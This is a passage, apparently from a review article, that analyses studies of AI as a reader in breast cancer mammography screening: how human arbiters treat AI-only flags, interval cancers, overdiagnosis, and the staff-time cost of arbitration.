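The AI arm's lead of 9 cancers could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that it was better at finding cancer. The result also doesn't show that the AI arm was as good for every group of women. On images from Siemens machines, its sensitivity was 5.7 points lower than the human arm's. That estimate is based on only 35 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from no difference to a loss of 14.3 points. Only 0.9% of the images used to train the AI system came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. A service that relies on Siemens machines would have good reason to run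 its own test before adopting the system.

### Where the early detections went

The arbiters treated cancers very differently depending on when the original services, or the women themselves, had discovered them.

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | AI arm, before | AI arm, after | Human arm, before | Human arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
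| Between screens (interval cancer) | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| At the next screen (next-round cancer) | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

The human arm starts at 100% in the first row by definition, because the cancers found at this screen are those that the original readers recalled. The AI system therefore can't do better than people on those cancers. It could do better in the other two rows, where the AI arm initially flagged 124 cancers and the human arm flagged 51. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 31 and 21, which removed most of the AI arm's lead. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the AI system as second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

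Some of the lost interval cancers were probably dangerous. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence*, studied another company's AI system at three British sites. Among the invasive cancers it flagged, 35.9% of interval cancers were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with 17.2% of those found at screening. The 35.9% figure is imprecise because few of the interval cancers had a recorded grade. It also describes the tumours at diagnosis, and they may have been less advanced at screening.

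A simulation based on earlier arbiters would have underestimated these losses. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, human arbiters had a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 52.5% on the examinations they reviewed. If Warren and colleagues' arbiters had kept 91.2% of the cancers flagged in the AI arm, sensitivity would have been about 60% instead of 49.2%. The earlier arbiters were judging cancers that at least one person had already noticed, whereas a cancer that only AI has flagged is likely to be harder for a person to see.

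Warren and colleagues' figures also show how often the process overruled the AI system when it was right and when it was wrong. The first two totals below follow from the percentages of cancers on which the AI system marked anything.

| Women whom the AI system flagged | Total | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screen | 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 105 | 80 (76%) |
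| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The 4% is partly due to the rules, since centre 1 sent women straight to the assessment clinic if the first reader also wanted to recall them. In the other two rows, the arbiters rejected the AI system's flags on future cancers about as often as they rejected its false alarms, so on future cancers they were not selective enough to improve on a fixed rule.

### The 93 overruled cancers

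The arbiters overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. Of these, 13 had a cancer found at the original screen, 28 had an interval cancer and 52 had a next-round cancer.

Xi and Golden (2026), who work at Google, write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the arbiters "mistakenly overruled" the AI system in these cases. That seems too harsh, because the AI system was often right that the woman had cancer but wrong about where it was. Experts not involved in the arbitration had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI system's boxes against those marks.

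| What the AI system marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not the other | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, an arbiter who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area had read it correctly. Recalling the woman might still have helped her, because the assessment clinic could have found the real tumour while investigating the wrong place. But the clinic could also have cleared the marked area and falsely reassured her. The 24 women with a single correct finding are the clearest missed opportunities, though even their tumours may have been too faint to justify a recall at the time.

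False marks may have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer and 0.12 across women without it. A pair that had just dismissed two obviously harmless areas might well have given the third less attention. However, the 36 women whose cancer the AI system failed to mark must each have had at least one false mark, so the averages don't show how much harm false marks did when the AI system had also found the cancer.

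Earlier mammograms are another possible explanation. The AI system doesn't use them, but the arbiters could compare them with the new images to see whether a suspicious area had changed. Of the 93 overruled women, 75.3% had earlier images, compared with 50.5% of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

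This difference may not mean much. Women with earlier images tend to be older, and older women are more likely to have cancer, so the 93 would probably include more women with earlier images anyway. When earlier images were available, arbiters said the images had changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases and 60.0% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, so the images seem to have had about the same influence in the overruled cases as in any others. Earlier images also help readers reject false alarms. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of live screening, readers looked at earlier images and then dismissed over half of the extra cases an AI system had sent them.

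The arbiters were dissatisfied with the AI system's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. This adds little information, because people who have just overruled an assessment are unlikely to be satisfied with it.

In a survey at the end of the study, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the system's information, the second-lowest of five options. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one trusted it very much. Asked an open question about when it was unreliable, 12 said that it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, which are often harmless), and 12 mentioned women with earlier images. Eighteen gave at least one of these answers, and six gave both.

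These doubts were reasonable. Only 584 of the 8,732 arbitrations, or about one in 15, concerned a woman with cancer. For every cancer on which the arbiters wrongly overruled the AI system, they correctly overruled about 25 false alarms. If they had upheld all of its flags, the recall rate in the AI arm would have risen from 3.9% to about 9.2%. One in 26 of the additional women recalled would have had cancer, sometimes in a place that the AI system had not marked.

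Simply trusting the AI system more would therefore be a poor solution. Warren and colleagues suggest showing how confident the system is in each mark, reducing false marks, building earlier images into the model and giving readers feedback on which of its flags turned out to be cancer. Showing confidence would be simple, since the system already calculates a score for each box. The study didn't test whether any of these changes would save more of the 93.

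### Cancers that neither reader flags

Arbitration can't detect a cancer that both readers miss. In the AI arm, both readers missed the cancer in 250 of the 723 women who had one, compared with 320 in the human arm. Even a perfect arbiter could not have raised sensitivity above 65.4% with AI or 55.7% without it. The AI system raised this maximum by almost 10 percentage points, but sensitivity after arbitration rose by only 1.2 points.

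Arbitration could detect more cancers if the first reader and the AI system made independent mistakes. The AI system missed about 40% of the cancers in this study, and first readers missed about 56% across the five services in Kelly and colleagues' study, which included these two centres. If those errors were independent, about 22% of cancers would be missed by both, but the actual figure was 35%. Some of this overlap would remain however good the AI system became, because some of the tumours had probably not yet formed.

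Interval cancers, which appear between screens, show the overlap most clearly. They make up about one in four breast cancers among women who attend screening in the UK, according to *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*. In Oberije and colleagues' data, the AI system flagged 31.7% of interval cancers and the first reader flagged 7.2%, so at least 61% were flagged by neither. In Warren and colleagues' data, the share flagged by neither was 68%.

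Replacing a person with an AI system also creates a few new shared errors. In the AI arm, the first reader and the AI system both missed cancers in three women that the original second reader had caught. These losses were few compared with the 73 additional interval and next-round cancers that the AI arm flagged before arbitration, but they were certain, whereas arbiters rejected most of the additional flags.

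Centre 2's rule of arbitrating agreed recalls can stop false alarms shared by both readers, but it also means that every correctly flagged cancer could be dismissed at arbitration. In the human arm, the pairs at centre 2 cleared 18 of the 183 women whose cancer the original service had found, compared with 8 of 169 at centre 1. The difference could be due to chance, and specificity after arbitration was almost identical at the two centres. Still, it is a reason for services that arbitrate agreed recalls to track the cancers their arbiters dismiss.

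### How far the results apply

Warren and colleagues tested one AI system, at one threshold per centre. A higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, might have made arbiters more willing to believe the remaining flags. A system that used earlier mammograms might also have performed differently.

The study also used old images. In late 2023 and early 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI system at the same two centres without letting it affect anyone's care. With thresholds based on the older images, it flagged 11.3% of women at one centre and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to change the thresholds after about two weeks. Arbiters working with the original thresholds would have faced far more false alarms than those in the study did, and it's unclear how many correct flags they would have upheld.

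Using old records also meant that the first readers had worked knowing that a colleague would read the mammogram too. They might have been more or less cautious if the second reader had been a machine. The sample also left out most women under 68 who had a normal mammogram and no later screen, so the results are weaker evidence about women who attend irregularly. Google developed the AI system, employs several of the study's authors and trained the arbiters, although a public research body funded the work.

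The arbiters always knew which opinion came from the AI system, because its boxes appeared on the images. The study therefore can't show whether arbiters who rejected a correct flag saw nothing suspicious in the marked area or discounted the mark because a machine had made it. Warren and colleagues point out that arbiters would also know the source in practice, and that their attitudes might change with training and experience.

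## Whether arbiters give the machine's objections enough weight

The arbiters in Warren and colleagues' study knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's care. In live screening, an arbiter who dismisses an AI-only flag may be sending home a woman with cancer. Researchers in Sweden, Scotland and Germany found that arbiters in live screening dismissed between 83% and 96% of AI-only flags. Most of those women probably had no cancer, but the arbiters may still have dismissed somewhat too many flags.

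### What the Stockholm panel did

ScreenTrustCAD was a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system made by Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' opinions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a consensus discussion, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman. They could see the AI system's score and the outlines it had drawn. The hospital used whichever radiologists were available, so some may have discussed mammograms they had already read.

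*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reported that flags from the two radiologists led to the detection of 250 cancers, and flags from one radiologist and the AI system led to 261. Flags from all three readers led to 269, so the AI system added 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal. In each of these 19 cases, the system had marked the place where the biopsy confirmed cancer.

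Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, then looked at how the panel treated different kinds of flag. This analysis covered 54,991 women, of whom 5,489 went to consensus discussion and 1,348 came back for tests. (The recalls below add up to five more than that total.)

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
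|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI system and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 97 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI system | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

The AI system alone and a single radiologist alone flagged almost the same number of women. The panel recalled only a third as many women after an AI-only flag as after a radiologist-only flag, yet found twice as many cancers among them (19 against 9). These numbers are small, and if the two kinds of flag were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still occur about one time in eleven. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* gives PPVs of 13% for AI-only flags and 3.07% for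 radiologist-only flags when only invasive cancers are counted. The gap is narrower for these cancers, at about 11 tumours against 8, or 6 against 4 per 1,000 flags.

When two readers flagged the same mammogram, the panel's results depended on whether one of them was the AI system, and chance can't explain the difference. The panel found 61 cancers when the AI system was one of the two. When both were radiologists and the AI system disagreed, the panel found 9, although it recalled 50% more women.

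Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* takes this as a sign of distrust and says radiologists are up to three times as likely to believe a person as an AI system. Dembrower and colleagues lean the same way. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they think the panel relied to different degrees on flags from software and flags from colleagues. But they point out that the AI system may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, the panel might have been willing to believe the AI system but unable to see what it had found.

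In their earlier paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggested a third explanation. When only the AI system had flagged a woman, the panel knew that two radiologists had already looked at her images and found nothing. It was reasonable to consider this, because two clearances are evidence that a woman is healthy. However, a woman flagged by only one radiologist also had two clearances, one from the other radiologist and one from the AI system. The panel seems to have found that combination less reassuring, even though it was followed by fewer cancers.

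The panel may have given too little weight to the AI system's clearances as well as to its flags. It recalled 623 women whom the AI system had cleared, and 18 of them (2.9%) had cancer. A German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found an even lower share. Among examinations that an AI system had tagged as normal but radiologists sent to consensus, 1,905 recalls led to 20 cancers, or about 1%. Whether finding one cancer justifies 34 false alarms, as in Stockholm, or 94, as in Germany, is a value judgement. If it doesn't, the remedy in Stockholm would be to recall fewer of the women whom radiologists flagged and the AI system cleared, rather than to recall more of those whom the AI system flagged.

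### Live reviews in Scotland and Germany

GEMINI, the Scottish study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI for an additional read. Its 10,889 women had ordinary double reading and arbitration without AI. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the 1,345 women whom only the AI had flagged, with up to three suspicious areas outlined on the images. They recalled 55 of these women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer.

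The recall share and PPV are close to those for AI-only flags in Stockholm, despite large differences between the studies. The Scottish AI system produced an AI-only flag for 12.4% of women, compared with 3.4% in Stockholm, and routine screening found about twice as many cancers per 1,000 women in Scotland. The Scottish reviewers also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes that might be malignant, as well as those with clearly suspicious findings, which might be expected to produce more recalls and a lower PPV.

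The Scottish figures give little reason to suspect that the reviewers held AI flags to a stricter standard. The PPV of their recalls was 20%, slightly below the centre's usual 21.9%. A fairer benchmark would probably be somewhat lower than 21.9%, because ordinary recalls include obvious cancers that both readers flagged. At the Northern Irish unit that Robinson and Johnston studied, about 13% of the women recalled after two people disagreed had cancer.

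Two other details suggest that the reviewers took the AI system's flags seriously. In routine arbitration, an arbiter working without AI had already cleared four of the 11 women with cancer. The reviewers also seem to have told stronger flags from weaker ones without seeing a score. At a higher operating point, the system would have flagged 896 of the 1,345 women. The reviewers recalled 45 of these (5.0%) and found 10 cancers. Of the other 449, they recalled 10 (2.2%) and found one.

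The reviewers also had specific reasons for most dismissals. In 53.6% of the cases they cleared, earlier mammograms showed no notable change. In another 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% it was calcium in a blood vessel. They saw no lesion in only 2.4%, so they could usually see what the AI system had marked and judged it harmless.

In a German study, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026) added Transpara, the AI system used in MASAI, to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. Two readers and a programme director held a consensus meeting to review every mammogram that a radiologist or Transpara had flagged, and they could see Transpara's results. The radiologists' flags alone led to the detection of 105 cancers, a rate of 0.68%. Adding Transpara's flags raised the total to 115, or 0.75%.

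The next table compares flags raised only by the AI with flags raised only by one or both human readers. The German counts were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Study | Who flagged | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI system only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | People only | 2,487 | 25.1% | 18 | 2.9% | 7 |
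| GEMINI | AI system only | 1,345 | 4.1% | 11 | 20% | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | AI system only | 861 | 17.3% | 10 | 6.7% | 12 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | People only | 1,041 | 39.8% | 13 | 3.1% | 12 |

The German panel was much more willing than the Stockholm panel to recall women whom only the AI system had flagged. Even so, it recalled these women less than half as often as women flagged by people, and both kinds of flag led to about 12 detected cancers per 1,000 flags.

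The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of AI-only flags as the panels in Stockholm and Scotland, but found only slightly more cancers per 1,000 flags. If the Stockholm panel had matched the German recall share and yield, it would have recalled about 240 more women and found about three more cancers. This suggests that the Stockholm panel was not dismissing many detectable cancers. The evidence is weak because the women and the AI systems were different and the German yield rests on only 10 cancers, so the true German yield could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21 per 1,000.

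Radiologists accept far more AI flags when most of the weak ones have been filtered out. In the nationwide German study, an AI system alerted radiologists who were about to call a suspicious mammogram normal. It was set to do this rarely, and they saw alerts in only 0.9% of examinations. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 91 per 1,000 alerts. The other reader would presumably have caught some of these cancers anyway, and the original reader, not an arbiter, decided whether to accept each alert. But the radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts, so they can't have a general aversion to AI advice.

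### What a high PPV says about the arbiter

The argument that arbiters are too strict with AI flags depends on their threshold, the lowest probability of cancer at which they would recall a woman. If the threshold is higher for AI flags, arbiters will recall fewer of the women the AI system flags, and those they recall will be more likely to have cancer. The Stockholm panel recalled fewer women after AI-only flags and found cancer in a larger share of them, so by this argument it must have required stronger evidence from the AI system.

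The first step is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. PPV is the average risk among the women the arbiter recalls, while the threshold is the risk of the least suspicious woman among them, so two groups can have the same threshold and very different averages.

The invented numbers below show how. Each row describes 1,000 flags, and the arbiter judges every woman's risk correctly.

| Flags from | Risk of cancer | Threshold | Recalled | PPV | Cancers among women dismissed |
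|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist | 150 women at 4%, 850 at 0.2% | 2% | 150 | 4% | 1.7 |
| AI system A | 50 women at 20%, 950 at 0.2% | 2% | 50 | 20% | 1.9 |
| AI system B | 50 women at 20%, 100 at 4%, 850 at 0.2% | 10% | 50 | 20% | 5.7 |

The arbiter treats the radiologist and system A identically, recalling anyone with a risk of at least 2%. Yet, much as in Stockholm, the arbiter recalls three times as large a share of the radiologist's flags, while the PPV is five times as high for system A's. This is because system A's flags are mostly either very suspicious or almost certainly harmless, while many of the radiologist's are slightly suspicious.

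With system B, the arbiter really is stricter and dismisses 100 women they would have recalled if a radiologist had flagged them. The recall share and PPV are the same as for system A, so the difference shows only in the cancers among the dismissed women.

Real AI flags may well resemble system A's. The Scottish reviewers could dismiss over half of the AI flags they reviewed because nothing had changed since an earlier mammogram, and that AI system did not use earlier images. A radiologist who can see the earlier images will not usually flag an unchanged area, so the radiologist's remaining flags will tend to be ambiguous.

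The Stockholm data allow a test. Suppose the panel judged risk accurately and used one threshold for everyone. Among women flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI system, those the panel recalled had an average cancer risk of 2.5%, so the threshold was at most about 2.5%, and every woman the panel dismissed had a lower risk. The panel dismissed 1,800 women flagged only by the AI system, and at most about 45 of them would be expected to have had a cancer that further tests could have found. Among the 388 women dismissed after flags from the AI system and one radiologist, the limit is about 10.

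A higher number would show that the panel had given the AI system's flags too little weight, but not whether distrust was the reason. To find out, researchers could show arbiters the same outlined areas without saying whether a person or an AI system had drawn them. A lower number would be reassuring but would not prove that the panel used a single threshold. System B's flags illustrate this, since the 950 dismissed women there have an average risk of only 0.6%.

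### Following up the dismissed flags

Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers among those dismissed after the consensus discussion. That period ended in 2024 for the last women to join, but the 2025 analysis still described this as future work, and the team does not appear to have published the results since. Interval cancer data from the Scottish study are not available yet either, and the German follow-up was too short to find these cancers.

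To tell whether arbiters give the AI system's objections enough weight, researchers would need to compare how often they dismiss flags from AI and from people, because panels also dismiss cancers that people have noticed. They would also need to compare the location of each cancer with the AI system's marks, as Warren and colleagues did.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that the 3% of examinations with the highest AI scores included 19.0% of all interval cancers, and the top 10% included 38.2%. Excluding cancers found at screening, about 1.3% of examinations in the top 3% and 0.7% of those in the top 10% preceded an interval cancer. The AI system in Stockholm flagged 5.7% of mammograms. If its dismissed flags carried a risk between 0.7% and 1.3%, roughly 13 to 24 of the 1,800 women would have had an interval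 cancer, well below the limit of 45.

Cancers found at the next screen would add to this number, perhaps enough to exceed the limit. Warren and colleagues' arbiters overruled the AI system on almost twice as many next-round cancers as interval cancers. However, some of these tumours would have been too small for an assessment clinic to confirm at the time, so not every later cancer means the arbiter made a mistake.

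The length of follow-up can greatly change how accurate human readers appear. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compared radiologists with three AI systems using different definitions of a missed cancer. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% when the researchers counted only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, but 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 months and 33% at 48 months. The AI systems did about as well as the radiologists with 36 months of follow-up, and worse with less. The radiologists themselves had recalled most of the cancers diagnosed in the first year, so a study with short follow-up will make almost any dismissal of the AI's objection look correct.

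In a 2025 Dutch study with four years of follow-up, Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues ran Transpara on 42,236 old mammograms from the national screening programme and matched the results to the national cancer registry. Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* that the records contained 291 cancers found at screening, 102 interval cancers and 187 cancers found later. Transpara flagged 61 of the 289 interval and later cancers, or about one in five.

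Of these 61 tumours, 57 (93%) were invasive when doctors found them, compared with 67% of the cancers found at screening. The 61 tumours were also more often larger than 20 mm. Ritse Mann, who led the study, told Comiteau that some had spread to the lymph nodes in the two to four years before they were found (*AI as effective as radiologists in detecting breast cancer*, 2025).

The study had no arbiter, but it shows what one would have had to work with. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports that sensitivity over the whole period was 60.2% for one radiologist plus AI and 51.7% for double reading, while specificity was 95.8% and 97.7%. One radiologist plus AI would have recalled 868 more women and flagged 49 more cancers, or one for every 18 extra recalls. That is a higher yield than the Stockholm panel's one cancer for every 29 recalls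 from a single radiologist's flags. But the Dutch figure assumes that a recall would have led to a diagnosis years early, and the clinic might instead have found nothing and reassured the woman.

Van Winkel and colleagues called for an effective way to arbitrate between human and AI recalls. They also argued that an AI flag can look like a false alarm because no radiologist agrees with it, yet turn out to be right years later. This complicates giving arbiters feedback, because those who learn only the assessment clinic's results will hear about every false alarm they upheld but not about the cancers they dismissed. Over time, they could become more sceptical of AI flags than the evidence justifies.

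### Whether finding more cancers is always a benefit

Some of the additional cancers counted so far as gains may be overdiagnosed, either because they grow very slowly or because the woman would have died of something else first. Treating these cancers can't help her, but doctors usually can't tell which tumours are harmless, so they treat nearly all of them. An arbiter who dismisses a flag on a harmless tumour therefore spares the woman treatment she doesn't need, even though the study will record a missed cancer.

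Van Winkel and colleagues reply that the interval and later cancers in their study were diagnosed anyway, through symptoms or screening, so finding them sooner "does not increase overdiagnosis". This is true of those 61 cancers, but only because the study selected them from a registry of diagnosed tumours. If Transpara had flagged a tumour that caused no symptoms and went undiagnosed for four years, the study would have counted the flag as a false positive. In live screening, the same woman might have had a biopsy and become a cancer patient. Old records therefore can't show whether upholding more AI flags would lead to more overdiagnosis.

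The German study gives more cause for concern. Nine of its 10 AI-only cancers were invasive, and all nine were Luminal-A-like, a type that responds to hormones and tends to grow slowly. This type made up 59 of the study's 99 invasive cancers, so the chance of nine out of nine is only about 1%. None of the 10 had spread to the lymph nodes. By contrast, the 13 cancers that Transpara missed included four triple-negative tumours, which are usually aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may raise concerns about overdiagnosis.

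Slow-growing cancers can still be harmful, and the AI-only cancers in the other two studies look more serious. In Scotland, seven of the 11 were invasive, all grade 2 or 3. The other four were ductal carcinoma in situ, three of them high-grade. In Stockholm, the trial's totals imply that five of the 19 were invasive cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes. One was a 9 mm tumour that had already spread in a 55-year-old woman whom both radiologists had cleared.

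Oberije and colleagues found that cancers flagged by AI and by human readers were similar in invasiveness, grade, size and lymph node status, and they expect similar outcomes for the women. But most of the screen-detected cancers in such a comparison are flagged by both. The cancers that only the AI system flagged, which an arbiter has to decide about, could still be different.

Counting cancers over several rounds of screening would give better evidence. If AI finds dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should appear later, but if it finds harmless ones, the total number of diagnoses will stay higher. The two years of follow-up that Gommers and colleagues reported for MASAI were too short to distinguish these possibilities.

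To reverse the comparison in Stockholm, overdiagnosis would have to be much more common among the cancers that only the AI system flagged. AI-only flags led to 10 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 flags, and flags from one radiologist led to 5. Even if all the cancers found through the radiologists' flags were dangerous, just over half of those found through AI-only flags would have to be harmless for the two kinds of flag to be equally useful. About 8 of the 19 AI-only cancers were not invasive. If all of these were harmless, AI-only flags would still have a small lead, at 6 per 1,000 against 5, although some of the invasive cancers might have been harmless too.

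## The cost of arbitration in staff time and delay

Arbiters need time to look properly at cases that only the AI flagged, and experienced readers are scarce. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, report that about one in four breast radiologists in the UK will probably retire within five years, and that some screening services already send mammograms elsewhere because they can't read them all. An AI system that replaces the second reader removes one human read for almost every woman. But it tends to create more disagreements, and settling a disagreement usually takes longer than reading a mammogram.

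### How many disagreements to expect

Suppose the first reader flags a share r₁ of women, the second reader flags a share r₂, and both flag a share b. The first reader alone then flags r₁ − b and the second alone flags r₂ − b, so

disagreement rate = r₁ + r₂ − 2b

A centre that arbitrates every recall, including agreed ones, sends r₁ + r₂ − b to arbitration instead. If the first reader recalls 5% of women (r₁), the AI system flags 7% (r₂) and both flag 2% (b), the arbitration rate is 8% when the centre arbitrates only disagreements and 10% when it also arbitrates agreed recalls.

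Centre 1 in Warren and colleagues' study arbitrates only disagreements, and its arbitration rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4% when the AI system replaced the second reader. The first two rows below are approximate figures derived from the published accuracy before arbitration.

| Share of women at centre 1 | Two people | One person and the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers' recall rates added together | 10.4% | 12.5% |
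| Flagged by both | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Flagged by only one, so sent to arbitration | 3.9% | 9.4% |

The AI system flagged more women than the person it replaced, which accounts for about 2 points of the 5.5-point rise. The rest came from the smaller overlap. Some of the extra arbitration might also have occurred with a second human reader who, unlike those at this centre, couldn't see the first reader's opinion.

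At centre 2, which already arbitrated agreed recalls, the rate rose only from 11.3% to 13.8%.

Lowering the AI system's operating point usually adds to the arbiters' work. Suppose the system flags another 100 women, 10 of whom the first reader had already recalled. At centre 1, those 10 cases would change from disagreements to agreements and the other 90 would become new disagreements, so arbitrations would rise by 80. At centre 2, they would rise by 90.

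The disagreement rate, and so the arbitration rate, can't be lower than the difference between the AI system's recall rate and the first readers'. When Kelly and colleagues first ran the system on live mammograms, its recall rate at one centre was 7.5 percentage points above the first readers', so at least 7.5% of women would have gone to arbitration. After the researchers raised the threshold, the system flagged 6.7% of women and first readers recalled 4.7%, so the minimum fell to 2%. At the other centre, the system still flagged 10%, more than five points above the first readers. The researchers had wanted a gap of no more than two points and a predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the usual one.

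Using an AI system doesn't necessarily raise the arbitration rate by much. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a simulation with 249,402 mammograms, the rate rose by about 1 percentage point when the AI system replaced the first reader and by 1.2 points when it replaced the second. It fell by 0.9 points when the system replaced both readers for low-risk and high-risk cases. All three designs removed about half of the human reads.

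### What the two London centres saved

Warren and colleagues counted reads and arbitrations separately at each centre.

| | Centre 1, two people | Centre 1, with AI | Centre 2, two people | Centre 2, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-line human reads | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |

At centre 1, the AI system saved 23,019 reads and added 1,267 arbitrations. An arbitration would have to take as much staff time as 18 ordinary reads to cancel the saving. At centre 2, where the system saved 22,583 reads and added 567 arbitrations, the break-even point is about 40 reads. In general, the break-even point is 1 divided by the rise in the arbitration rate, because the AI system saves one human read for each woman whose mammogram it reads.

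Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a read. On that assumption, the total at centre 1 falls from the equivalent of 50,493 reads to 33,809, a saving of 33%. At centre 2, it falls from 57,956 to 38,208, or 34%.

The published savings are higher, at 36% and 44%. Dividing the net saving by the first-line reads alone reproduces both figures, so the calculation probably left arbitration out of the starting total. The omission matters more at centre 2 because it arbitrates more cases. The lower figures are a better measure of the reduction in total work.

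These calculations also leave out the 4,354 women (8.7%) whose mammograms the AI system couldn't read. If two people read each of those mammograms, first-line reads fall by 46% instead of 50%. If those mammograms also needed arbitration at the usual human rate, total reading time across the two centres would fall by about 31%. Kelly and colleagues, who included unreadable cases and counted arbitration in the starting total, found a similar fall in reading time of 32.1% for five English services, although arbitrations rose by 60.3%.

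### How long an arbitration takes

The factor of five comes from a British study of computer-aided detection that Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson published in 2005. A radiologist's read took 25 seconds on average, and an arbitration took 132 seconds. If two people each spend 132 seconds on an arbitration, it takes more than ten times as much staff time as a single read.

Hovda and colleagues had timings for 438,484 Norwegian screen readings, after excluding any longer than ten minutes. The mean was 41 seconds and the median 25. They put the mean consensus discussion at 132 seconds, with two or sometimes three radiologists present. With an average of 2.5 radiologists, a discussion takes as much radiologist time as about eight readings. For their own estimates, they allowed one minute for a reading and five minutes for a discussion, because some of the work happens outside the recorded times.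 On those figures, the equivalent is 12.5 readings.

The next table applies each ratio to the counts from the London centres, without the unreadable mammograms.

| Cost of one arbitration | Saving at centre 1 | Saving at centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 reads (Khoo and colleagues' timings) | 33% | 34% |
| 8 reads (Norwegian measured times) | 24% | 27% |
| 12.5 reads (Norwegian planning times) | 13% | 20% |

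The AI system saves time in every row, but at centre 1 the saving shrinks by more than half between the first row and the last.

The saving can disappear if arbitration rises more sharply. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a 2023 simulation at four British and Hungarian centres, the arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, so the break-even point was only 11 reads per arbitration. The reported saving of 30% to 44.8% assumes that an arbitration takes as much work as one to four reads. At five reads the saving would be 25%, and at 12.5 reads the workload would rise by about 5%. The simulation used an older system that wrongly flagged about a tenth of healthy women at the British centres.

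This assumes that the extra cases take as long as ordinary arbitrations, but they may be quicker. In GEMINI, the Scottish study, a researcher timed the senior readers' reviews of AI-only flags with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Cases | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 0.8% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 5.3% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 16.7% |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 31.3% |

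Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about half a minute. An ordinary arbitration at the same centre takes one to two minutes, and a first or second read takes 30 to 60 seconds. Most AI false alarms therefore seem quick to dismiss. But the Scottish reviewers knew that routine reading had already cleared all these women. An arbiter with only one human opinion and a conflicting AI flag might reasonably take longer.

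### GEMINI's alternatives

GEMINI also shows that a service can design its workflow so that fewer disagreements reach an arbiter. It assessed 17 workflows, one of them live and the rest wholly or partly simulated. In "triage negatives", the AI system replaces the second reader only if it and the first reader both clear the woman. Otherwise, a second person reads the mammogram, and an arbiter steps in only if the two people disagree. In "triage", the AI system also replaces the second reader when it and the first reader agree on a recall.

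The main workflow combined triage negatives with the additional read. The percentages below are changes from ordinary double reading, with one arbiter reviewing each AI-only flag.

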